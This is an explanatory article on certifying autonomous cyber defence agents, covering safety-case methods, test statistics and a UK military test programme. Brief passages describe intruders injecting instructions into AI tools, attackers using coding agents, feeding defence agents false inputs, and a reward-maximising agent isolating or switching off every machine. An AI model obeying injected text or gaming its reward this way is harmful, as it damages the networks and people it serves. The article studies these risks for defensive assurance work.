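# Certifying autonomous cyber defence agents that reconfigure live networks

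## What cyber defence agents do and what certifying one means

A cyber defence agent is software that observes a computer network, chooses defensive actions and carries them out, wholly or partly without human approval. It uses much the same information as a human security analyst, such as alerts from detection tools, log-in records, lists of running programs and traffic between machines. It can block a connection, suspend an account, stop a program, delete a file or rebuild a server from a clean copy. It can also isolate a machine, an account or a whole segment of the network to stop an attack from spreading, which security staff call containment.

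Most security software does less than this. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) describes current tools as largely "watchers", which raise alerts and quarantine suspect files but leave people to plan response and recovery. Research has also concentrated on detection. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) surveyed work that applied one branch of machine learning to security and found five times as many applications in detection as in response.

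A cyber defence agent can itself damage the network it defends. Here, "harmful action" means a change by the agent that disrupts a service the network exists to provide, whether or not an attack is under way. Isolating a hospital's records server is a harmful action even if the server is infected, though it may still be the right decision. Engineers who build autopilots and driverless cars have long had to show that a machine should be allowed to act without human approval, and they have methods for doing so. The question is whether those methods can also justify letting software reconfigure a working network without approval.

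### Three kinds of agent

The simplest kind of agent follows rules that a person wrote in advance, such as isolating a machine when a particular alert fires. Companies already run such rules on platforms for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR). Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), writing about cyber defence policy, distinguish traditional automation from agents in the fuller sense by who has the authority to decide. Traditional automation executes actions that someone approved beforehand, while an agent weighs the context and chooses among several permitted responses. A reviewer can read a fixed rule and work out when it will fire, though the rule can still take a server offline as quickly as a more sophisticated system can. In *Set of ACR development guidelines*, written for the Dutch research organisation TNO, Ali and Fransen (2025) argue that scripted logic is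 the better choice wherever conditions are stable and predictable, because autonomy makes a system harder to understand and maintain.

Other agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the agent picks an action, the simulator works out the result, and a formula scores that result with a number called the reward. A second program then adjusts the agent so that it earns more reward. Many rounds of this produce a neural network that maps observations to actions by rules that nobody wrote or can read. Lohn and colleagues examined the winning entry in one research competition and counted 20,938 adjustable numbers across its networks, which is tiny for the field but far too many to inspect by eye.

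The newest agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The model receives alerts and logs as text and writes the next command, which ordinary software then executes. Such an agent can try any command its account has permission to run, rather than choosing from a numbered list of moves. Attackers have already used this design. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) describes an intrusion into Argentine healthcare networks in which one copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, chose each task and a second copy carried it out. Defenders could divide the work in the same way.

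A defence agent built on a language model would carry an extra risk, because the model reads text that an intruder may have written. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its Global Threat Report that in 2025 intruders injected malicious instructions into legitimate generative AI tools at more than 90 organisations and got the tools to produce commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike does not single out defence agents among those tools, but a defence agent reads logs, file names and email subjects, and an attacker can put words into any of them.

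### Requirements and architecture

A 2023 study by Lohn and colleagues gives the fullest account of what a cyber defence agent should be. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University produced the study jointly, and each published its own edition. Lohn and colleagues interviewed 23 specialists in Britain, the United States and Australia. CSET's edition, *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, defines agents as systems that harden machines, manage networks, detect threats, respond to intrusions and recover from them "without direct human tasking", and that "independently compose and implement safe, proportionate and effective courses of action". Software that regularly breaks the network it guards would not meet this definition, because its actions would not be safe.

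The interviewees also supplied six requirements for a trustworthy system, on top of ordinary performance.

| Requirement | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Adaptability | The system stays useful as attackers' methods change. |
| Auditability | It records its decisions and the reasons for them, so that people can check afterwards that its actions were lawful and proportionate. |
| Directability | Human operators can redirect it or shut it down. |
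| Observability | Operators receive enough data to know what is happening now and how well the system is performing. |
| Security | Outsiders cannot steal the agent or tamper with it. |
| Transferability | It works on real networks that do not exactly match the one it trained on. |

These six are headings for a test plan, without pass marks. Lohn and colleagues call for official guidance on thresholds but do not propose any themselves. None of the six limits the disruption that the agent may cause, so a certifier would have to add a limit. When Lohn and colleagues wrote in June 2023, they knew of no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use, though they meant wide-ranging agents, not narrower products such as Microsoft's automatic containment.

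The usual reference for how these agents work internally is a NATO design. In 2016 NATO set up a research group, IST-152, to plan software that could fight malware aboard a military vehicle, ship or drone whose radio link the enemy might be jamming. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting design, which has five functions.

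- Sensing and world state identification: the agent gathers data about the machine and about itself, and compares the picture with patterns it knows. A problematic match triggers planning.
- Planning and action selection: a planner proposes one or more responses from a repertoire. A selector checks them against the agent's goals and the technical constraints, trims what does not fit and adds preparatory or precautionary steps.
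- Collaboration and negotiation: where communication is possible, the agent consults other agents or a command centre and settles on a joint conclusion.
- Action execution: the agent carries out the plan in order while monitoring both the progress of each step and its effects. Any status other than "done" leads it to adjust the plan.
- Learning and knowledge improvement: the agent compares what it achieved with its goals and updates its knowledge.

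In this design, the selector is the main safeguard against carrying out a bad plan on a live machine. Because the selector is part of the agent, a fault or an intruder that corrupts the agent may also corrupt this check.

### How fast attackers move

The main argument for autonomy is speed. Security companies track "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to a second. CrowdStrike reported that criminal intrusions averaged 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The average was 1 hour 58 minutes when the company introduced the measure in 2018, according to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* (2026), a Russian news article. The same article reports that the median time for one criminal group to hand stolen access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The fastest intruders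 that Palo Alto Networks investigated went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes.

Attacks run by AI agents are even faster at some steps. Columbus reports that the agent in the Argentine case changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defences blocked its first attempt, and 17 minutes later it had five password hashes from the server that controls log-ins. CrowdStrike estimates that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, compared with a few dozen for a person. An AI agent took 12 minutes 42 seconds to complete a whole attack on a decoy system that Amazon had set up.

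Defenders tend to lose more time responding to an attack than detecting it. In September 2026 attackers broke into the ticketing system of the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure through two previously unknown flaws, then used AI agents to carry out the rest of the attack. According to *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт*, the institute's team noticed within 19 minutes. A better detector would have saved at most those 19 minutes, while preparing a first response took another 19 hours and containing the attack took nine more.

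These numbers warrant caution because most come from companies that sell defensive products, and the most striking are single fastest cases. CrowdStrike could watch the AI-run campaigns because the attackers had left their tools in open directories, so the sample leans towards careless intruders. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond*, drawing on reports from Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, adds that these attacks can leave telltale bursts of activity and that many still succeed through basic security gaps. Lohn and colleagues point out that large file transfers take time and that some automated attackers go slowly on purpose to avoid notice. The figures are good evidence for automatic containment in the first minutes of an intrusion, but much weaker evidence for letting an agent rebuild servers or rewrite settings unsupervised,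 since that work can often wait for a person.

Kott gives two other reasons, which do not depend on speed. There are too few human experts, and malware may begin by cutting or faking the link to the remote centre where the experts work.

### A factory network as the running example

A small simulated network will illustrate the later arguments. It comes from the second Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE) Challenge, an open competition that *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail. The network supports a factory and has thirteen machines in three subnets. The first subnet has five user machines. The second has three enterprise servers and the host the defender works from. The third has three operational machines and the operational server, which the factory depends on.

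An attacker starts with full control of one user machine and tries to reach the operational server. The attack has fixed stages: find other machines, find the services they run, exploit a weakness, gain full control ("root access"), and disrupt the target. One scripted attacker, B-line, already knows the layout and takes the shortest path. Another, Meander, explores each subnet thoroughly before moving on. A third, Sleep, does nothing, which tests whether the defender can leave a healthy network alone.

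The defending agent makes one move per time step. It can monitor the whole network, analyse one machine closely or set up one of eight kinds of decoy to slow the intruder. It can remove malicious files, which works only if the attacker does not yet have root access, or restore a machine, which works even then. It can also do nothing. Eleven of these moves need a target, so thirteen machines give 143 choices, and monitoring and doing nothing bring the total to 145. (Lohn and colleagues count 158.)

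One more action, *isolate*, is an addition to those in the published challenge. It cuts a machine off from all the others until someone reconnects it. Real defenders rely on it heavily, and most of the hard questions about certification involve it.

The reward at each step is

R = −0.1(h − 1) − s − r − 10i

where h is the number of ordinary machines and s the number of servers under the attacker's full control, r is 1 if the defender has just restored a machine, and i is 1 if the attacker has just disrupted the operational server. The "− 1" excuses the machine that the attacker holds from the start, which the defender cannot clean. The best possible score is zero.

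This formula has a gap that matters for safety. The penalty for a restore is 1 whether the target is an idle user machine or the server that runs the factory. If isolation were added without a penalty, a well-trained agent would learn to isolate everything at the first opportunity. Lohn and colleagues give a simpler example of the same failure, in which an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems can achieve it by switching them all off.

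### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018), the report of a 2017 NATO workshop in Prague, lists among its questions how to ensure that an agent takes no "undesirable destructive actions". The architecture that followed does not guarantee this. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent may "break" a friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data, and Kott later compared it to a robot that "by necessity, must be given a chain saw". They would weigh the risk of such damage against the death or destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did not act.

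Suppose an alert about a machine has probability p of reflecting a real intrusion. Isolating the machine causes a loss of service, C, whether the alert is true or false. Leaving it connected causes a loss, L, if the intrusion is real. If isolation would fully stop the attack, it is the better choice when pL is greater than C.

The CAGE weights assign a penalty of 1 to restoring a machine and 10 to each step of disruption at the operational server. A restore that prevents one such step is therefore worth making whenever p is above 0.1, which means acting on very weak suspicion. But if the restored machine is the operational server, and rebuilding it stops the factory for one step, C is also about 10. Even near-certainty would then not justify the restore unless it prevented more than one step of disruption. With the same agent and the same alert, the two calculations differ only in the harm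 done by the restore itself, which the factory's owner knows better than the agent's developer does.

Estimating p is no easier. CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, because intruders had used valid credentials and approved connections. An agent that suspends accounts on suspicion will therefore often have to distinguish an intruder from an employee who looks the same. Testers have to measure the harm from wrong guesses directly, which the Sleep attacker allows. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* reports that a British military evaluation did this by checking for ill effects from the defensive agent when no attack was in progress.

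### Safety case, certification, authorisation

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated operating context. The operating context is the range of networks, services, attackers and conditions that the claim covers. For the factory agent, it might be the thirteen machines, their normal workload and attackers who behave like B-line or Meander. The claim would not cover an intruder who behaves differently, even if the agent's test results were good.

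Certification is a formal decision, by an authority independent of the developer, that a system meets stated requirements. Authorisation to operate is a network owner's decision to accept the risk of running a system on that network. One certificate can cover every copy of a product within its operating context, while an authorisation covers a single network, whose owner can withdraw it at short notice. An agent can have either one without the other. A factory might turn down a certified agent because nobody on the night shift could reconnect a machine it had isolated, and a company that wants to deploy quickly might authorise an agent that no outside body has examined.

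Lohn and colleagues found that in 2023 owners and vendors, rather than policymakers, made almost all the decisions about how much autonomy to allow, and that commercial secrecy made the systems hard for outsiders to judge. They suggest levels of autonomy like those for driverless cars, based on how complex an action is and how much damage an error would do. Each level could have its own testing requirements, and the permitted level might change with the threat. Under such a scheme, the factory agent might set up decoys freely but need approval to restore the operational server.

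Each of these decisions must also specify a fallback for when the agent may no longer act. The fallback can be a preset safe action, a simpler controller or manual control. Specialists disagree about manual control. Kott thinks live human intervention will probably make things worse. He compares it to a passenger grabbing the wheel of a driverless car when a pedestrian steps out, and adds that driving at least suits human abilities, whereas the volume and pace of network events do not. He would have people shape the agent beforehand and adjust its goals and constraints when they have time. Lohn and colleagues think a defender may be able to slow the network down, or switch to a fully manual mode, so that people can keep up. Kott argues from an analogy, and his typical setting is a vehicle with no expert aboard and no trustworthy radio link. An office or factory with its own security staff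 is a much better place to try manual control, provided that the staff are on duty and know what the agent has already changed.

### How networks differ from aircraft and cars

Three features of networks could defeat methods that work elsewhere, and the cases in later sections test them.

The first is an opponent who adapts. Turbulence does not change in response to an autopilot, so engineers can measure how often severe gusts occur and design for them. The intruder in Argentina, by contrast, had a new approach within half a minute of being blocked. Lohn and colleagues warn that skilful attackers can feed an agent false inputs that lead it to the decision they want, and that an agent running on the machines it defends would be easy to steal and take apart. An attacker with a stolen copy can practise against it in private until something works. A failure rate measured in testing therefore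 applies to the attackers in the test, and may be a poor guide to how the agent would perform against one who has studied it.

Networks also change all the time. A company may add machines, move services to the cloud and install updates every week, whereas the manufacturer of a certified aircraft cannot alter the design without fresh approval. Lohn and colleagues report that learned agents tend to fit their training scenario so closely that slight changes disrupt their performance. They also report that it was not clear how to add a device to an agent's responsibilities at all, because the shape of its neural network fixes the possible actions before training starts. A fourteenth machine in the factory would create eleven new actions that the existing agent could not choose, and the agent's certificate might no longer apply.

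Finally, a network has no obvious safe state. A driverless car in difficulty can usually pull over and stop, and an airliner can hold level flight while the crew look for a runway. But if the factory agent isolates every machine, the factory stops. If it changes nothing, an intruder already inside carries on towards the operational server. If it hands over to people, they may need 19 hours to prepare a response, as the team at the Dutch institute did.

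## A safety case for one agent, built with the York method

A safety case for the factory agent would have to address all three of these difficulties in writing before anyone switched the agent on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent does not isolate the operational server by mistake". Evidence establishes facts, such as a log of test runs. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

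The argument is the easiest part to neglect. A log of 1,000 clean runs in a simulator supports a claim about the simulator. To apply that result to the factory, the writer must also show, with separate evidence, that the simulator behaves like the factory. Writers of safety cases therefore split a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be supported by evidence a reviewer can inspect. They often draw the result as a tree in a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom and the assumptions at the side.

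Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that the regulator sets goals and the operator shows how it will meet them, because detailed rules fall behind when an industry changes quickly. Offshore oil and the railways adopted safety cases after fatal accidents in the 1980s. The approach is appealing for cyber defence, which also changes quickly, but the older industries had well-specified systems with known ways of failing, as Lee and colleagues point out. A learned agent on a live network is not well specified, and its ways of failing are not known.

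There seems to be no published safety case for a cyber defence agent. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) is the closest in subject. It offers a template for arguing that a general AI model is not capable enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. It treats the AI as a possible attacker, so it does not help to show that a defender will leave its own network working. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a case for a learned component that brakes a car when a pedestrian steps out. It is a useful example of a finished case, although a case for a cyber defence agent must also deal with attackers who study the software for weaknesses.

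The SMIRK case follows one of three complementary methods developed at the University of York. SACE covers an autonomous system in its setting, AMLAS covers a component that learned its behaviour, and the BIG argument combines both with an ethical case for using the system at all.

### SACE: the system in its setting

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides safety assurance into eight stages, which a team revisits as it learns more.

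1. Operating context: the team defines what the system may do by itself, the conditions it will work in and the scenarios it will meet.
2. Hazardous scenarios: at each point where the system makes a decision, the team compares the true state of the world with the state the system believes it is in, and works out where each available choice would lead.
3. Safe operating concept: the team states what "sufficiently safe" means and writes requirements for the whole system. It may also define a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions for use when, say, a sensor has failed.
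4. Safety requirements: the team breaks these down into requirements for each subsystem and component, checking that the original intent survives.
5. Design: the team justifies its design choices against the requirements.
6. Hazardous failures: the team looks for new dangers that the design itself has introduced.
7. Operation outside the context: the team shows that the system recognises the edge of its operating context, crosses it safely and follows a minimum-risk strategy on the other side.
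8. Verification: the team tests the system, proves properties of it mathematically, or does both.

The safety case depends heavily on the level of detail in stage 1. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose operating context lists "walls". The robot's laser sensor may not detect translucent walls, so the description has to include what the walls are made of. A network description that lists "servers" is also too vague if one of those servers checks everybody's passwords.

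Stage 7 matters more for networks than for most machines because networks leave their described context so often. The team has to consider late recognition, false alarms, and rapid switching in and out of context, which a contractor's laptop could cause by joining and leaving the network all afternoon. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside its context for a minimum period after each crossing. They also allow indirect measurements where direct ones are impossible, such as using the speed of a car's wipers to estimate the intensity of rain.

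SACE assumes that people have already agreed what "sufficiently safe" means, covers only the work done before deployment, and deals with one autonomous system at a time. The first two limits matter for the factory, whose owner has to choose an acceptable rate of harm and keep the safety case valid as the network changes.

### AMLAS: the learned component

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) introduced AMLAS, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. The method has six stages: setting the scope, writing safety requirements for the learned model, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. A team that follows the method produces 34 documents and other pieces of evidence.

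The second stage turns a safety requirement into something an engineer can measure. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the example of a driverless car that must obey stop signs. From the car's speed and braking distance, they derive a requirement that its object detector find the sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres. Two further requirements limit false detections to under 1% of frames and position errors to 1.2 metres. They then replace all three with a minimum score of 0.90 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, which the detector must also reach in rain, fog and glare. Because that score combines missed signs, false detections and position errors, the team must show separately that a detector scoring 0.90 meets each of the three original limits. The reward in the factory simulation is also a combined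 score, so a high reward does not show that the agent seldom interrupts the operational server.

AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples, and Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models. A reinforcement learning agent instead learns from experience it generates by acting. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method as AMLAS-RL. It mainly changes the data stage, where it replaces the datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers do not see while they build the system.

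Imrie and colleagues test the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. The vehicle must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it succeeded in 60.2%, averaged 15.94 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 7.56%. The verification team's 500 random trials gave similar figures. When the team ran 250 trials with the vehicle starting close to the obstacle, success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. The vehicle had failed two of its three requirements, so its developers had to return to an earlier stage.

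Some of the passes rest on weak evidence. With 1,000 trials, chance could move a success rate of 60% by about three percentage points either way, so 60.2% is poor evidence that the true rate is above 60%. The drop to 57.6% could also be due to chance, so the time in unsafe zones is the clearer failure. The requirement states that the vehicle stays under 20 steps on every mission, and an average of 15.94 does not show that.

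The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle and checked the requirements against it. In the published formulas, the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle are swapped. As written, the first formula requires the vehicle to hit the obstacle in at least 60% of missions. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since the reported results make sense, but it shows why SACE calls for a written justification that each formal property means the same as the requirement it represents.

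### The BIG argument: who bears the risk

BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Habli and colleagues place an ethical argument at the top of the case, a system argument based on SACE beneath it, and arguments about individual AI models at the bottom. AMLAS supplies the bottom layer for a model trained for one purpose. General-purpose models have a separate argument, with evidence from capability tests, outside audits and attempts to make the model misbehave. A defence agent built on a language model would need this separate argument, for which the methods are much less settled.

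The ethical layer covers whether benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's freedom are shared fairly among everyone affected. One of its claims is that no group carries risk without getting some benefit. In the factory, the security team gains most directly from a fast-acting agent, while the production staff lose a shift's work if it isolates the wrong machine. The production staff also benefit if the agent stops a real attack, but they have good reason to want a say in how often interruptions are acceptable.

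### An illustrative case for the factory agent

The following case is an illustration. Nobody has built it for a real agent, and its limits are invented. Its top claim is:

*The agent's own actions interrupt the operational server's service on no more than one day in 10,000.*

An interruption here means that the agent's actions stop the factory's operational machines from using the server for more than a minute. One day in 10,000 is about once in 27 years. An owner unsure what number to choose could start from current performance. In an example given by Habli and colleagues, the designers of a satellite wildfire detector limited false alarms to 52 a month, the average of the existing alert service. A factory could likewise count how often its own staff take the server down by mistake.

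An agent that never acted would satisfy this claim. The wildfire designers avoided this problem by pairing their limit on false alarms with a requirement to detect 95% of the fires in view. A full case for the factory would likewise need a second top claim, about how often attackers get through. This illustration covers only the first claim.

**Operating context.** The agent may use all its moves, including isolation. The context sketched earlier covered thirteen machines under their normal workload and attackers like B-line or Meander. To support a safety case, it must also list the software on each machine and the scenarios the agent will meet: quiet days, intrusions that begin on a user machine, software updates, nightly backups and a technician connecting a laptop. Suppose also that the operational server checks passwords against one of the enterprise servers, a dependency that a simple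 list of machines would not show.

**Hazards.** SACE's comparison of truth and belief gives the following results for an alert about the operational server.

| True state of the server | What the agent believes | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Leave it alone | Safe |
| Clean | Infected | Isolate or restore it | The factory stops for no benefit |
| Infected | Infected | Isolate or restore it | The factory stops and the attack may end |
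| Infected | Infected | Leave it alone | The attacker may stop the factory |
| Infected | Clean | Leave it alone | The attacker may stop the factory |

In SACE, a hazardous scenario consists of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. It excludes the agent's belief because that is only a possible cause. In one hazardous scenario, the agent is watching the network, the operational server is clean and busy, and the agent isolates it. In a less obvious one, the agent isolates the enterprise server that checks passwords after seeing an alert on it. The operational server stays connected, but nobody can log in to it.

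**Safety requirements.** Isolating the operational server interrupts its service even when the server is infected, so under the top claim the agent can almost never do this on its own. Four requirements follow.

- R1: The agent shall not isolate or restore the operational server without a person's approval.
- R2: The agent shall not isolate or restore any machine that the operational server depends on without a person's approval.
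- R3: While the network differs from its recorded description, the agent shall only monitor and set up decoys.
- R4: When the agent leaves its operating context, it shall alert a named person and tell them every change it has made.

Hawkins and colleagues describe limiting a system in difficulty by narrowing either the conditions in which it works or what it may do by itself. R3 limits what the agent may do by itself, since nobody can stop a network from changing. Penalising violations during training can encourage the agent to respect R1 and R2, but runtime monitoring, a fixed check outside the neural network, could enforce both more dependably.

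**Evidence.** The claims under the top claim differ widely in how much evidence a developer could produce today.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Position today |
|---|---|---|
| The operating context is complete | An inventory, a record of traffic, and a map of which machines depend on which | Obtainable for thirteen machines, though it goes out of date |
| The team has found the hazards | Decision tables and a review by factory engineers | The method exists, but no published example covers a defence agent |
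| The agent stays within the agreed rate in simulation | A large number of clean test runs | Obtainable with enough computing time |
| The simulator matches the factory | Comparison with trials on real machines | Weak for learned agents, which often falter when details change |
| The rate holds against attackers outside the test | Attacks by people trying to trick the agent | Such attacks can reveal failures, but cannot establish a rate |
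| The agent recognises when it has left its context | Tests with unfamiliar machines, traffic and attacks | Simple for a new machine, hard for a new kind of attack |
| The fallback works | Drills with the staff who would take over | Obtainable, but specific to one site and one team |

The last row deserves more attention than it usually gets. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to regain steady control of an autonomous car, even though steering is a familiar task. They also warn that people who seldom take over lose the skill, and that handovers tend to come at the hardest moments. A drill on a quiet afternoon would therefore overstate how well the night shift would cope during an attack.

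### How many clean trials a rate needs

The simulation claim is the only one in the table that reduces to arithmetic. Each trial is one simulated day on the factory network, and p is the true chance that the agent interrupts the operational server on any one day. If the days are independent, the chance of n consecutive days without an interruption is (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose all n trials are clean. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

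(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

A claim of one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials, or 82 years at one simulated day per trial. Running them on the real network would be infeasible. In a simulator that takes a minute per day, they would take one computer three weeks.

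The trial counts in AMLAS-RL's example show how far ordinary testing falls short. If the developers' 1,000 trials had all been free of collisions, they would have supported a claim that the collision rate was at most three in 1,000. The 5,000 runs behind the mathematical model, if also free of collisions, would have supported a limit of about one in 1,700.

One interruption in the record raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim needs roughly 47,000 trials. Retraining the agent after such a failure produces a different agent, so the count restarts at zero, although developers will be tempted to continue the old count.

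The case should also state a separate bound for days under attack, when the agent is most likely to act. If 3,000 of the 30,000 simulated days have an attacker, the overall bound is one in 10,000, but the bound for days under attack is one in 1,000.

### Why attackers and network changes break the calculation

The formula assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the same conditions the agent will meet in service. An adaptive attacker deliberately violates this assumption. For example, a rare pattern of log-ins might make the agent cut off the password server. If the pattern occurs by chance on one day in a million, 30,000 trials have a 97% chance of missing it, and the agent will pass. An attacker who finds the pattern by practising on a stolen copy of the agent can then produce it every day. The failure rate rises from one in a million to nearly 100%, although the agent has not changed.

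Successful attacks are also not strictly independent. An attacker who finds a trick that works on a defence agent will use it again, and every other site that runs the same agent becomes vulnerable on the same day.

The vehicle that struggled when it started near an obstacle shows a mild version of this problem. Its verification team chose a difficult starting position and results got worse, but an intruder would keep looking for the worst position available. Random trials estimate how common failures are in the test conditions, whereas a defender facing an intelligent opponent needs to know whether the opponent can find and trigger a failure. Having skilled people try to defeat the agent tests this more directly, though a failed attempt shows only that those people did not succeed in the time they had.

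Changes to the network cause a different statistical problem. Suppose the 30,000 trials come from 300 versions of the factory network, with 100 simulated days on each. If the agent's success depends almost entirely on the version, nearly all 100 days on any one version will have the same result, so the testers have only about 300 independent results and the bound becomes one in 100. If all 30,000 trials use a single version, the testers learn almost nothing about the others. Any error in the simulator makes this worse because it affects every trial.

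A rate of one day in 10,000 means one day in about 27 years of service, but the network may stay the same for only a week. The rate can still be useful for comparing two agents or for showing that one is too dangerous to deploy. However, it applies only under stable conditions, and should appear in the safety case with those conditions.

### Arguing the case again after a change

SACE stops at deployment, so the owner needs another way to keep the safety case current. Habli and colleagues describe a safety case for AI as "living" and expect it to change as evidence arrives from use.

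If the factory adds a fourteenth machine, the operating context is no longer accurate. The team has to update it, find out what the new machine depends on and what depends on it, and look for new hazards. The agent will also need retraining, so the earlier test results will no longer apply. Thirty computers could repeat the 30,000 trials in about 17 hours, but the review by people who understand the factory will take longer.

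After the agent is retrained, the safety case can keep its operating context and list of hazards, but none of the test evidence about the old agent still applies. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier of a language model may update it without the system's owner having any control, so the owner cannot assume that the version in service is the version that passed. A cautious owner would insist on a fixed version or treat every update as a new agent.

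A change in the threat is the easiest change to miss, because nothing in the factory looks different. If intruders start planting false alerts to provoke the agent, the earlier tests are still accurate records of how it handled B-line and Meander, but they are less relevant. The team must revise its description of the attackers, look for hazards that the new technique creates and write new tests. Somebody must also be responsible for noticing such changes, since they won't be visible in the agent or the network.

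Software can do part of this work. *ACCESS* (2024) proposes building a system around an assurance case that develops with it, and moving some safety checks from design time to runtime. Its worked example is an autonomous underwater vehicle. Lee and colleagues would connect claims to live measurements, with one tool to build the case, another for independent assessors to check it, and a registry to keep each approved version. In the factory, a program could compare the machines on the network with the recorded list every few minutes and apply R3 as soon as it found a difference. Such a program can detect that a claim has lost its support, but it cannot supply the missing evidence or identify a hazard that nobody has considered.

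### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

A team arguing that its system is safe may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Critics of safety cases, among the best known of whom is the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, call this confirmation bias. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists it among four published criticisms. The others are a lack of guidance on building good arguments, dependence on a healthy regulatory culture, and poor ways of expressing uncertainty.

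The usual cautionary example is the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, cite Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the loss as a warning that the method can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. They also acknowledge the critics' point that robust evidence for the method's effectiveness is lacking, and that industries adopt it because it seems sensible.

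Defenders of the method reply that a good case should record the arguments against itself. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a procedure called Assurance 2.0 to a sample case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Writers using the procedure attach "defeaters" to their claims, which are specific reasons a claim might be false. Several defeaters in the sample remain unanswered, and its writers accept that this leaves the argument incomplete. They also suggest another defeater, that the case may consider only financial harm.

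This only partly solves the problem, because a team that wants approval can write down weak objections and answer them easily, and then the list of defeaters only adds paperwork. Keeping the verification plan from the developers, as AMLAS-RL does, is a stronger protection because it does not depend on anyone's willingness to criticise their own work. Cyber defence also has an advantage over aviation, because it has professional testers who break into networks. An owner could pay them to write the defeaters, and pay more for each one that the developer fails to answer.

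The illustrative case would immediately face several objections. The simulated traffic may omit something that happens only at the end of the month, such as a large backup that resembles data theft. The map of dependencies may be incomplete, so the agent could obey R2 and still stop the factory. An intruder may plant false alerts on a machine that looks unimportant but is not. The first two objections call for measurements on the real network, and the third calls for a limit on how much the agent can disconnect when its judgement is wrong. Simulating more days would not answer any of them.

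## The UK military test programme for cyber defence agents

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which does research for the Ministry of Defence, spent several years collecting test evidence on cyber defence agents. Its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) paid companies and universities to build software that could protect and repair the networks aboard military vehicles, ships and drones without human help. It also paid a separate company to evaluate the software.

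The *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* from Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, describes a four-year programme ending in March 2025, with over 100 research tasks and more than £20 million of funding. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) dates the start to March 2022, which would make it a three-year programme. Frazer-Nash led the track that supplied the agents, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, led the track that supplied the test environments, measurements and evaluations.

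Certification requires builders and testers to be separate, but the separation here was incomplete. QinetiQ led development of the simulator in which the builders trained their agents, then tested the agents in it, so any error in the simulator could mislead both sides in the same way. QinetiQ also gave its findings to the builders, who used them to improve the agents. This is good engineering, but an agent adjusted after every evaluation will gradually come to fit the evaluator's tests. AMLAS-RL's hidden verification plan avoids this problem.

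ARCD also had no published pass mark. QinetiQ lists "acceptance frameworks" among the work still to do before anyone deploys these agents, so the programme evaluated them but did not certify them.

### From simulator to cyber range

QinetiQ's test process has six phases, which the company does not name in its public account. The evaluators test and refine in repeated cycles. They keep a list of the main risks, estimate each one, and update the estimates as evidence comes in.

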